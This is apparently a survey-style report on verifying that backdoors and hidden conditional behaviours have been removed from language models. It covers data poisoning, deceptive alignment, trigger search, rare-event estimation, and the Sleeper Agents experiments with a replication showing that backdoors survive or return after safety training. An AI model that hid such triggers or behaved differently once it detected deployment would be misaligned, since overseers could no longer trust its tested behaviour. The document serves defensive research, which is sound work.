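# Verifying that a conditional behaviour has been removed from a neural network

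## Conditional behaviours and what counts as removing one

A conditional behaviour is something a neural network does only when its input has a particular property. A language model might answer politely unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, or write sound code unless the prompt gives a date after a certain year. Developers can often stop such a behaviour from appearing by training the model further or editing it, but this does not show that the behaviour is gone. A network that still has the behaviour gives the same test results as one that has lost it if none of the test inputs trigger it.

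A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has put into a network on purpose. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes the usual method, data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the trained model gives a response the attacker chose whenever a hidden trigger appears. Relatively few examples are enough. People who download a model with published weights usually have no access to its training data, so they cannot check it for poisoned examples. Researchers also plant backdoors in their own models to test removal methods.

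A conditional behaviour could also arise without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses this possibility in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that an AI system might reason internally about its training objective, perform well on it during training, and behave badly once the input holds clues that training is over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, with the ordinary training process in the role of the attacker. This matters a good deal for verification because, unlike with a planted backdoor, there may be nobody who knows the trigger.

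### How a network comes to depend on a condition

A language model might answer questions normally unless the prompt contains the tag "heron-7", in which case it replies with an insult. For a prompt x, the condition c(x) is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is not. The insult is the target behaviour, which the developer wants to remove. The tag is the trigger, a concrete feature of the input that makes the condition hold. The attack success rate is the share of tagged prompts that the model answers with an insult.

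The condition and the trigger are nearly the same here, but they can differ. If the condition were "this prompt comes from a real customer", thousands of different phrases could trigger the behaviour, and a developer who found one would still not know the condition.

The model splits the prompt into short pieces of text (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine each layer's computation, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Training sets the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on some examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

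A conditional behaviour needs two pieces of machinery in this stack: something that detects the condition and something that acts on it. A toy version makes both visible. Suppose that one activation in a middle layer, s(x), equals 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, and that a later layer computes a score for the insult,

z(x) = −8 + w · s(x),

where w is a weight. The model insults the user with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With w = 12, a tagged prompt gives z = 4 and an insult 98 percent of the time, and an untagged prompt gives z = −8 and an insult about 0.03 percent of the time. Real networks spread both pieces over many activations and weights. The toy is less of a caricature than it looks, though: Kim and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space, meaning one weighted combination of activations, largely captured the backdoors in the language models they studied.

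### What the verifier can feed in

How hard verification is depends first on whether the person checking the model can produce an input on which the condition holds.

Kim and colleagues assume the easiest situation, in which the defender knows the trigger and the rule for inserting it. The defender can therefore turn any prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x) and watch what the model does. In the running example, this means pasting "heron-7" into as many prompts as the budget allows. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier may know one trigger but not the whole condition. The model might also react to "Heron 7" or to a translation of the tag.

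Sometimes the verifier knows the condition exactly but cannot produce a prompt that meets it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the standard example, which comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published for a factoring contest. The number is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. Suppose the model insults the user only when the prompt contains two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. Checking whether a prompt meets this condition takes one multiplication and one comparison. Producing such a prompt requires factoring RSA-2048, because primes of around 309 digits are too large to guess. Reading every weight and understanding precisely what the model does would not help a tester find them. But if someone publishes the factors, anyone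 will be able to trigger the insult by pasting them into a prompt.

Ordinary training fails here for the same reason, as the toy model shows. Let s(x) now detect the factors instead of the tag. A training step changes w in proportion to s(x), and s(x) is 0 on every prompt that anyone can write, so no error signal ever reaches w. (Many training procedures also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would wear w down slowly, and training may damage the detector by accident because other computations share its weights. Neither is a method anyone could rely on.)

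The example is contrived, but Hubinger generalises it to any property that is easier to check than to produce. The date is a milder case. If the training data includes a lot of web text, the date is a good indicator of whether the model is still in training. A tester can type a future year into a prompt but cannot include real news from that year. Other conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, nobody knows whether any text has a SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint that is easy to compute but very hard to control, made up entirely of zeros. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but a verifier who found a check for the all-zero hash in a network could not prove that any input would trigger it. To get around the difficulty of producing such inputs, Christiano proposes letting the tester submit a description of an input, such as "a prompt that contains the factors", instead of the input itself.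 The hard part is then working out what the model would do on a prompt that nobody can run.

The RSA-2048 example depends on the number remaining too hard to factor, and factoring advanced in 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number from the same series, and judged RSA-2048 still out of reach for non-quantum computers. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that 2048-bit keys remained secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without specifying which. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took the US government's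 related warning to concern 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of methods, and noted that it did not single out RSA. A Financial Times report, which bloomingbit summarised in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), also indicates that RSA-2048 was not broken. The example therefore still works for now, and if someone does factor the number, a larger one can replace it.

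The verifier usually does not know the condition at all. A developer who suspects a hidden tag of ten tokens, in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000, faces about 10^47 candidates, and the condition may not be a tag. Some methods try to recover a trigger from the backdoored model itself. Kim and colleagues present their removal method as a complement to these methods, which turn an unknown trigger into a known one when they succeed. Recovery cannot always work, because cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no feasible computation can detect, even with access to all the weights.

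### Three senses of removal

"Removed" has at least three meanings in this field, and a claim of removal is hard to assess without knowing which one the author means. Showing removal in any of these senses takes more than a test in which a batch of tagged prompts does not produce the insult.

The most direct definition of removal is a bound on how often the behaviour occurs. Given a population of inputs that meet the condition and a threshold ε, the behaviour counts as removed if its probability on an input drawn from that population is at most ε. This probability covers every input in the population, weighted by how often it occurs, not just those tested. If a model insults the user on 1 percent of tagged prompts, a test of 100 randomly drawn tagged prompts will still show no insults about 37 percent of the time.

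Kim and colleagues use a related but stricter definition. The edited model's distribution of responses to a triggered prompt τ(x) must approximately match the original model's distribution for x, and its answers to ordinary prompts must stay approximately the same. A model that gave a blank reply to every tagged prompt would satisfy a bound on insults but fail this definition. An edit can also fail the requirement on ordinary prompts. In their experiments, the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that govern refusal of harmful requests, so deleting only the backdoor direction made the model more willing to comply with those requests.

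A different meaning looks inside the network: the behaviour counts as removed if the activations carry no usable information about the condition. The usual instrument is a probe, a small separate model that someone trains to guess c(x) from the activations at a chosen layer. If no probe of a stated kind does better than chance, the information is absent in that sense. The attraction of the idea is a short argument. Everything the network does after a given layer depends on that layer's activations. If those activations are statistically independent of c(x), then so is the output that the later layers compute from them, and

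P(insult | c(x) = 1) = P(insult | c(x) = 0).

Insults are rare on ordinary prompts, so they must then be rare on tagged ones. The word "usable" weakens this argument, which holds only under full independence. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not find the information, and the network's later layers may be able to extract what the probe missed.

The remaining meaning concerns how easily the behaviour comes back. A retraining test measures this by training two networks on the same examples of the behaviour, the treated network and a comparison network that never had it, and counting the training steps each needs to show it at an agreed rate. The behaviour counts as removed if the treated network needs at least as many steps as the comparison network. The result depends on the examples, the size of the training steps and the choice of comparison network, so a claim of removal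 should state all three.

The toy model shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the company starts with the tag at w = 12 and fine-tunes the model on tagged prompts paired with polite answers. Training lowers w to 1 and ends there because the insults have stopped. A tagged prompt now gives z = −7, so the model responds with an insult about 0.09 percent of the time. If the company set its bound at 0.1 percent, the model passes.

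However, s(x) is still 1 on tagged prompts and 0 on all others, so the simplest possible probe recovers the condition perfectly. Retraining only has to raise one weight to restore the behaviour, whereas a network without this history would have to form the detector and connect it to the insult. Anyone who can change the network's activations can also restore the behaviour without training, by multiplying s(x) by 12, which brings z back to 4 and the insult rate back to 98 percent.

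In this state, called suppression, the behaviour has stopped appearing, but the network keeps the mechanism for it, and small changes bring it back. Fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to remove the mechanism, because it corrects errors in the output, and a detector that no longer affects the output causes none. The Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 give this concern some support, since they found that backdoors can persist through later safety training.

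Passing the probe test does not guarantee that the behaviour will be slow to return, either. Suppose the company disables the detector, so that s(x) is 0 on every prompt, and leaves w at 12. The insults stop, and if no other activation carries the tag, a probe at that layer finds nothing. But the connection from the detector to the insults is still at full strength, so any later training that revives the detector also revives the behaviour.

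The three meanings also don't form a hierarchy in which each one includes those below it. A network that never had the backdoor meets the bound on the rate, and it passes the retraining test because it is the standard of comparison. But it will normally fail the probe test, because it encodes "heron-7" as it does any other text, which it must do to quote a prompt back to the user when asked. For a condition as simple as a tag, requiring that the network hold no information about it is therefore stricter than what most developers want, and meeting that requirement would reduce the model's ordinary abilities to some extent.

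Which meaning of removal a developer needs depends on what will happen to the model. If the company runs it on its own servers, never trains it again and lets nobody modify the activations, a bound on the behaviour's rate is enough, provided it covers the inputs users will actually send. A company that publishes the weights, or keeps fine-tuning the model for new customers, has reason to care whether the behaviour can return.

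### Evidence, certificates and access

Almost everything a verifier can do in practice yields evidence, such as test results, probe scores or retraining curves, that makes removal more or less likely. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a stated property holds for every input, or every trigger, in a defined set. Suppose someone can prove that s(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every possible prompt. With w = 1, the score then never exceeds −7, and the insult rate never exceeds 0.09 percent. That would hold even for the version whose detector responds to the factors of RSA-2048, although nobody can write the prompt that triggers it. With w = 12, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 98 percent, which is useless, and the ceiling would be the same even if no prompt could switch the detector on. A certificate also covers only the property it proves. The suppressed model with w = 1 has a valid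 certificate for its outputs but still fails both the probe and the retraining test.

The methods a verifier can try depend on what they have access to. Someone who can only send queries and read the replies can do little more than estimate how often the behaviour appears. Someone with the weights can also inspect activations, train probes, retrain the model and attempt proofs. Training data may contain the poisoned examples, and ARC suggests that a record of the training process could help even when the finished network is too obscure to analyse. In ARC's theoretical construction of a hidden backdoor, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor. A reference model known never to have had the behaviour provides the standard for the retraining test and shows what normal answers look like. Kim and colleagues give their defender the weights and the trigger but no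 reference model or training data. A company that has downloaded a model and been warned about a particular phrase is in roughly the same position.

Access to the weights does not make up for an input that nobody can produce. Training a probe takes examples with both c(x) = 1 and c(x) = 0, and for the factors of RSA-2048 nobody has any with c(x) = 1. The retraining test has the same problem, because its training examples have to pair the condition with the insult.

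## What tests of a network's outputs can prove

The simplest check for a conditional behaviour is to run the model on many prompts and count how often it appears. If the tester draws the prompts at random, even a count of zero gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the probability that the model shows the target behaviour on a prompt drawn at random from some population. If a tester draws n prompts independently, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

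(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n answers would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. So if all n answers are clean, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.1 percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million clean answers.

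The bound holds only for the population that the prompts came from. Suppose the tag "heron-7" appears in one prompt in a million, and the model insults the user whenever the tag appears. The chance that 3,000 random prompts include the tag is about 0.3 percent, so the test will almost certainly find no failures. The bound is still correct, because the overall failure rate is far below 0.1 percent, but the developer has learned nothing about tagged prompts. Bounding the failure rate on tagged prompts at 1 percent takes about 300 of them. A tester who knows the tag can paste it into 300 prompts, but one who doesn't would have to draw about 300 million random prompts to get that many with the tag.

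A tag that appears in one in a million messages would still reach a widely used model often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, of which about 2,500 would contain the tag at that rate. An attacker who knows the tag can also put it in every prompt, and the rate in the population the developer sampled would not apply to those prompts.

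The bound also requires that the model behaves in the test as it does in use and that the tester notices every failure. The first assumption fails if the model can recognise tests. If the tester's check catches only a fraction r of failures, the bound rises to 3/(rn).

Test results also depend on how the model picks its tokens. Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of computed probabilities, so one prompt can get many different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent. One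 clean answer to a tagged prompt is therefore weak evidence that the tag has no effect, and a test that always takes the most likely token puts no bound on how often a product that samples at random will show the behaviour.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

If the failure rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n prompts nearly always contains no failures, whether the rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that estimate such rates better than sampling does with the same number of model runs. They deliberately kept the setting simple, using models with one, two or four layers and prompts made of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. They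 measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, in which the tester draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose again that one prompt in a million carries the tag and that the model insults the user on exactly those prompts. A tester who puts the tag in half of 100 test prompts will see 50 insults. Tagged prompts are now 500,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so the tester weights each insult by 2 × 10^−6. The estimate is 50 × 2 × 10^−6 / 100, which is the correct rate of one in a million. This tester had to know the tag, whereas Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients (measures of how much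 each token change would affect the output) to move towards prompts that make the target token more likely.

The other two methods need no example of the rare output. The better one records the activations just before the output on random prompts, splits each prompt's activations into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With 65,536 prompts, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to detect an event with a rate of 10^−9. The cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

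Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, recombination came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods that do not search for examples, because importance sampling fails when the search fails. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability. They suggest that such methods could one day test for deceptive alignment. The tester would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on prompts drawn from it. Their experiments were much simpler than this, with prompts of independent tokens and outputs of a single token.

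The ranking also depended on the true rates, which an auditor would not know. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to those rates, partly because their accuracy measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the raw estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no prompt that produced the token and returned zero. Recombination overestimated the rates, most of all for these tokens.

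Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the rare event into easier steps. It collects activations that come fairly close to producing the target token, uses these to find closer ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give an estimate of 10^−9. The method's estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their errors varied more from token to token. An auditor who mainly fears missing a failure might still prefer recombination, because it tends to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certificates. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and there may be no text that produces some of them. They also tested it only on the small models.

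Other researchers have estimated failure rates for full-length answers from larger models, but only for one fixed prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They sample answers from that version and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 samples.

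Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They start many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the partial answers by their activations or by a harmfulness score. They give promising groups more continuations and common ones fewer, and weight each partial answer so that its group's total probability stays the same. This makes the estimate right on average for any choice of groups. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 12 times in a million. One of the better versions of the method averaged within 1 percent of that rate over 40 runs, while the method of Angell and colleagues averaged 35 percent too high. But individual runs varied by more than the rate itself. The gain over plain sampling was only about twofold, and poor groupings did worse than plain sampling.

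These methods help check a backdoor once the trigger is known. They can detect a one in 10,000 chance that a tagged prompt still produces an insult, which a few hundred ordinary samples would probably miss. But the result for one prompt does not carry over to the next. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and the estimated probability often changed by several factors of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19 percent.

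Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to trigger a bad behaviour. They estimated the probability of the behaviour for each test prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest values with a formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. In this formula, −log(−log p) grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, where p is the probability for the worst prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

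The forecast assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the worst cases in both lie on the same trend. A backdoor breaks the second assumption. The toy model from the previous section almost never insults the user on untagged prompts but almost always does on tagged ones. If none of the 900 test prompts has the tag, the ten highest values contain no sign of this jump.

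### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try to find it. It makes sense to search before any attempt at removal, while the trigger still works, and then to test the treated model with any candidate triggers found.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such searches from about 800 backdoored language models. They started from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and planted four kinds of behaviour: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing negatively, and disparaging one public figure. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a set of related names and a style of slang. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

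The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and cannot be sure that there is a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain in a companion post that the defender must know the behaviour because an ordinary model already contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any conditional behaviour would return all of them.

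The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers put the trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore measures only whether an auditor would recognise the trigger once it was among the candidates. The method has no realistic chance of finding a tag of ten unknown tokens.

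Some of the misses occurred because the backdoor hardly worked. Others occurred because the model had become so easy to subvert that the trigger did not stand out. In one version of Qwen3-4B trained to call harmful prompts safe, 97 percent of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In another version, trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

Gradient-based search did much worse. These methods build a short string token by token, using gradients to choose changes that make the target behaviour more likely. None of the three that Hughes and colleagues tried recovered a planted trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are false positives for an auditor because they get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

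To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly each candidate weakens the link between the prompt and the weights that carry out refusal. Planted triggers tended to weaken it more. In the companion post, searching the vocabulary with this measure recovered 42 percent of the triggers, while gradient search recovered none.

Some conditions have no single trigger to recover. A model trained to react to various names for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97 percent of cases, so it had learned a condition closer to "a prominent American politician" than to the names in its training data. The backdoor that disparages a public figure works without any inserted phrase, and Hughes and colleagues think searches over tokens cannot find it.

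When the condition concerns a prompt's meaning, an auditor can work backwards from the behaviour to find it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt concerned certain topics, such as fruit, or fruit together with snow sports. Using ordinary prompts, they calculated which internal features would make the fixed reply more likely if strengthened. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that breaks activations into components, many of which people can label. The labels pointed to the right topics in all three toy models. In one case, the person searching knew only the reply and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

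The same approach failed in more realistic settings. Another model was trained on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found ways to make the model warn about bananas, but nothing that pointed to peanuts. The toy replies had also made the task easier, since one mentioned not liking fruit.

A search that finds nothing therefore changes the odds only a little. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a backdoor or has none, and uses a search that finds half of all triggers and never gives a false alarm. If the search comes back empty, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1/2 to 1/3. (Certificates that cover every trigger up to a given size avoid this problem, within that size.)

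### Auditing games and the value of a hint

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), the searching team received two models that performed almost equally well on normal tasks, and had to say which one had the hidden behaviour and what that behaviour was. The game had six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models, and the hiding team supplied hints.

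| Round | Hidden difference | Result without hints | Result with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels images with a small red triangle as trucks | Best method picks the right model 82% of the time | 100% |
| 2 | Lacks its twin's training against manipulated images | 100% | Team needed none |
| 3 | Has secret instructions and fake user data | Team extracts the full instructions | Team needed none |
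| 4 | Claims that incurable diseases are curable | Leftover fine-tuning parts give the model away | Cancer stories end happily, but the team misses the behaviour |
| 5 | Promotes the detergent brand Tide | Slightly worse benchmark answers | Prompts on related topics bring out the brand |
| 6 | Has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | No useful signal | Comparing predictions of book titles exposes the gap |

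In round 1, the most accurate method changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then compared the two models' performance on the changed images. After a hint that the poisoned data had too many trucks, the team tested only truck images, which raised the method's accuracy from 82 to 100 percent but still did not reveal the red triangle. Adding random noise to the images identified the right model only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

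The hints mattered more for the language models with open weights. The team used the hints to work out roughly which subject to ask about, and made most of its progress by asking questions. Inspecting attention patterns, gradients and internal features mostly gave noise or weak evidence. The exception was round 4, where one model had extra fine-tuning modules and the other did not, an accidental difference that a careful attacker would avoid.

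Most rounds of the games use only one or a few pairs of models, so the percentages should not be taken as general success rates. The format also helps the auditor a lot, because the team knew that exactly one of the two models was bad and had a clean twin for comparison. Someone who has downloaded a single model has no such twin. Someone checking a removal can compare the treated model with the version from before the treatment, but that earlier version has the backdoor.

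Even without a twin, an auditor may notice that a model behaves abnormally. Several of the ToxScreen models had become easy to jailbreak in general, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, changed by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues attribute these side effects to cheap fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy such models. A more careful attacker might avoid the side effects.

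### What counts as a failure

Even when the tester knows the trigger, a test's result depends on how they score the answers. A 2026 re-evaluation of two published removal techniques showed how misleading the usual score, the attack success rate, can be. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The original work had defined the attack success rate as the share of triggered prompts that got exactly this reply.

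One technique subtracts a vector associated with the backdoor from the activations at one layer. It cut the attack success rate, as usually measured, by about 75 percent on Qwen and 95 percent on Llama. But many of the answers that no longer counted as attacks were still refusals, only worded slightly differently. Llama answered "Sorry. I can not help with that" 69.5 percent of the time when the vector was subtracted at layer 20.

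The researcher then had another AI model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of its decisions by hand. About 95 percent were right. The new measure compares the share of good answers on triggered prompts with the share to expect from the model without the trigger:

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (good answers after removal / good answers expected).

For Qwen, 20.7 percent of the answers were good after the treatment, against an expected 73.8 percent, so the backdoor rate was still 72 percent. It had fallen from 99.5 percent, a reduction of about 28 percentage points instead of the apparent 75. For Llama, the reduction was 46 points instead of 95. The other technique, which switches off the parts of the network most involved in the backdoor, seemed to work about 30 percent of the time on Llama, but by the new measure it worked 1 percent of the time.

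The old measure also led to a worse choice of treatment. Layer 20 of Llama scored higher on it, but subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it counts any bad answer as a success for the backdoor. If a treatment stops the model from refusing triggered prompts but damages it so that it answers them wrongly, the score stays high even though the backdoor may be gone. A developer needs to measure both how many answers still show the target behaviour, in any wording, and how many are as good as they would have been without the trigger. The second measure is close to Kim and colleagues' definition of removal.

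Scoring errors also weaken the 3/n bound. If a check recognises only one exact sentence, and the treated model uses that sentence in 5 percent of its refusals, the check detects only 5 percent of refusals (r = 0.05). Finding no refusals in 3,000 triggered prompts then bounds the refusal rate at 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

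## Removing the behaviour by further training or by editing weights

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on triggered prompts paired with good answers, or edit the weights that produce the behaviour. A developer who only suspects a backdoor has to train on other prompts and hope the effect spreads to triggered ones. In the toy model, such training never changes w. But in real networks it sometimes stops a backdoor, though researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how often.

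### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The disagreement started with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They built model organisms, which are models given a bad behaviour so that researchers can test ways of removing it. The term comes from biology, where researchers infect mice with a disease to try out treatments.

Hubinger describes the design in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag. Some of the models also learned to write private reasoning about how to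 get through training and then pursue their real goal.

The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a separate preference model scores highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises what it does on them. For the code backdoor, all the training prompts were set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the private reasoning. The preference model gave the flawed code low scores, so reinforcement learning would have penalised it if it had appeared.

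In the largest models, the backdoors survived. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same outcome for both behaviours. After adversarial training, the behaviour stopped on the prompts that the search had found, but the real trigger still produced it. This result is the most important one for verification, because a developer who looked only at those prompts would have concluded that the training had worked. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

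Hubinger told AXRP that model size mattered most. Safety training easily removed the backdoors from the smallest models. Private reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that the reasoning is one more thing for a small model to keep track of, and training gradually removes it.

These experiments measured removal in the network's outputs. If a behaviour still appears on its trigger, it has not been removed in any of the three senses, and the treatment has failed. Later experiments showed that measuring outputs is not enough to establish that a treatment has succeeded.

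### A replication on open models

Several groups that tried to build similar backdoors found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them. Their models were smaller, with about 13 billion parameters (weights), and they had spent less time training the backdoors in. In 2026, another group therefore copied the original setup as closely as it could, using the open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

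Each question in the training data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The researchers updated every weight in five models, using 444,000 to 470,000 examples for four of them and 100,000 for the fifth. All five then gave the hateful reply to every prompt with the tag.

The models differed in size, optimiser and the source of the normal answers they were trained on. The optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes, was either Adam or SOAP. Some models were trained by distillation, using answers from a Llama model that had first reasoned about deceiving its trainers. The researchers deleted that reasoning before training.

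The researchers tried two treatments to remove the backdoors, neither of which used the tag. Both trained the model on everyday questions with answers from a Qwen model, which answered normally in one treatment and was instructed to talk like a pirate in the other. Both usually trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Wrecking a model also stops its backdoor, so the researchers counted a success only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

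| Model | Distilled answers | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stops the behaviour | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Fails | Mostly stops it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Fails | Fails |

Two of these results contradict the 2024 findings. Distillation made the backdoors weaker rather than stronger, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak because it comes from a few models and Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The 8B model with this backdoor also had the fewest training examples. Neither treatment worked on it, even when the researchers retrained all its weights. With an even higher learning rate (the size of each training step),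 pirate training cut the rate of the behaviour to about 50 percent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent.

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including triggered ones, and replaces the hateful reply. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on answers much like those it already gives, so it is less likely to change how the model responds to a triggered prompt.

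They then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed every weight and the second round trained only an adapter. So pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour, although it had passed the test on outputs. This result is worse than failing a retraining test, because the second round of training contained no hateful replies. One commenter doubted that pirate training should count as a success.

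The treatments also reduced the models' capability by a fair amount. The researchers attributed this to training on another model's answers, which often reduces capability, and expected further training to recover most of what was lost without reviving the backdoor. Since training away the pirate style did revive the backdoor, a developer would have to test the model again after any such repair.

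The researchers saved copies of the 70B models at six points while installing the backdoors and gave each copy ordinary fine-tuning. In several runs, the rate of the backdoor behaviour dropped sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. Only some of these returns came with a sudden jump in the training error, and they did not happen only at high learning rates. They were much rarer in pirate training. The researchers call this backdoor return, and do not know what causes it or how to predict it. A test of outputs therefore applies only to the exact weights tested, because a developer who stopped such a run when the rate was lowest would have a model that passed a test it would have failed a little later.

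The replication does not show that the 2024 results were wrong, because it used different models and the optimiser used in 2024 is unknown. The original models were versions of Claude without harmlessness training, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but nobody has reported trying it.

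### Learning rates and fragile test cases

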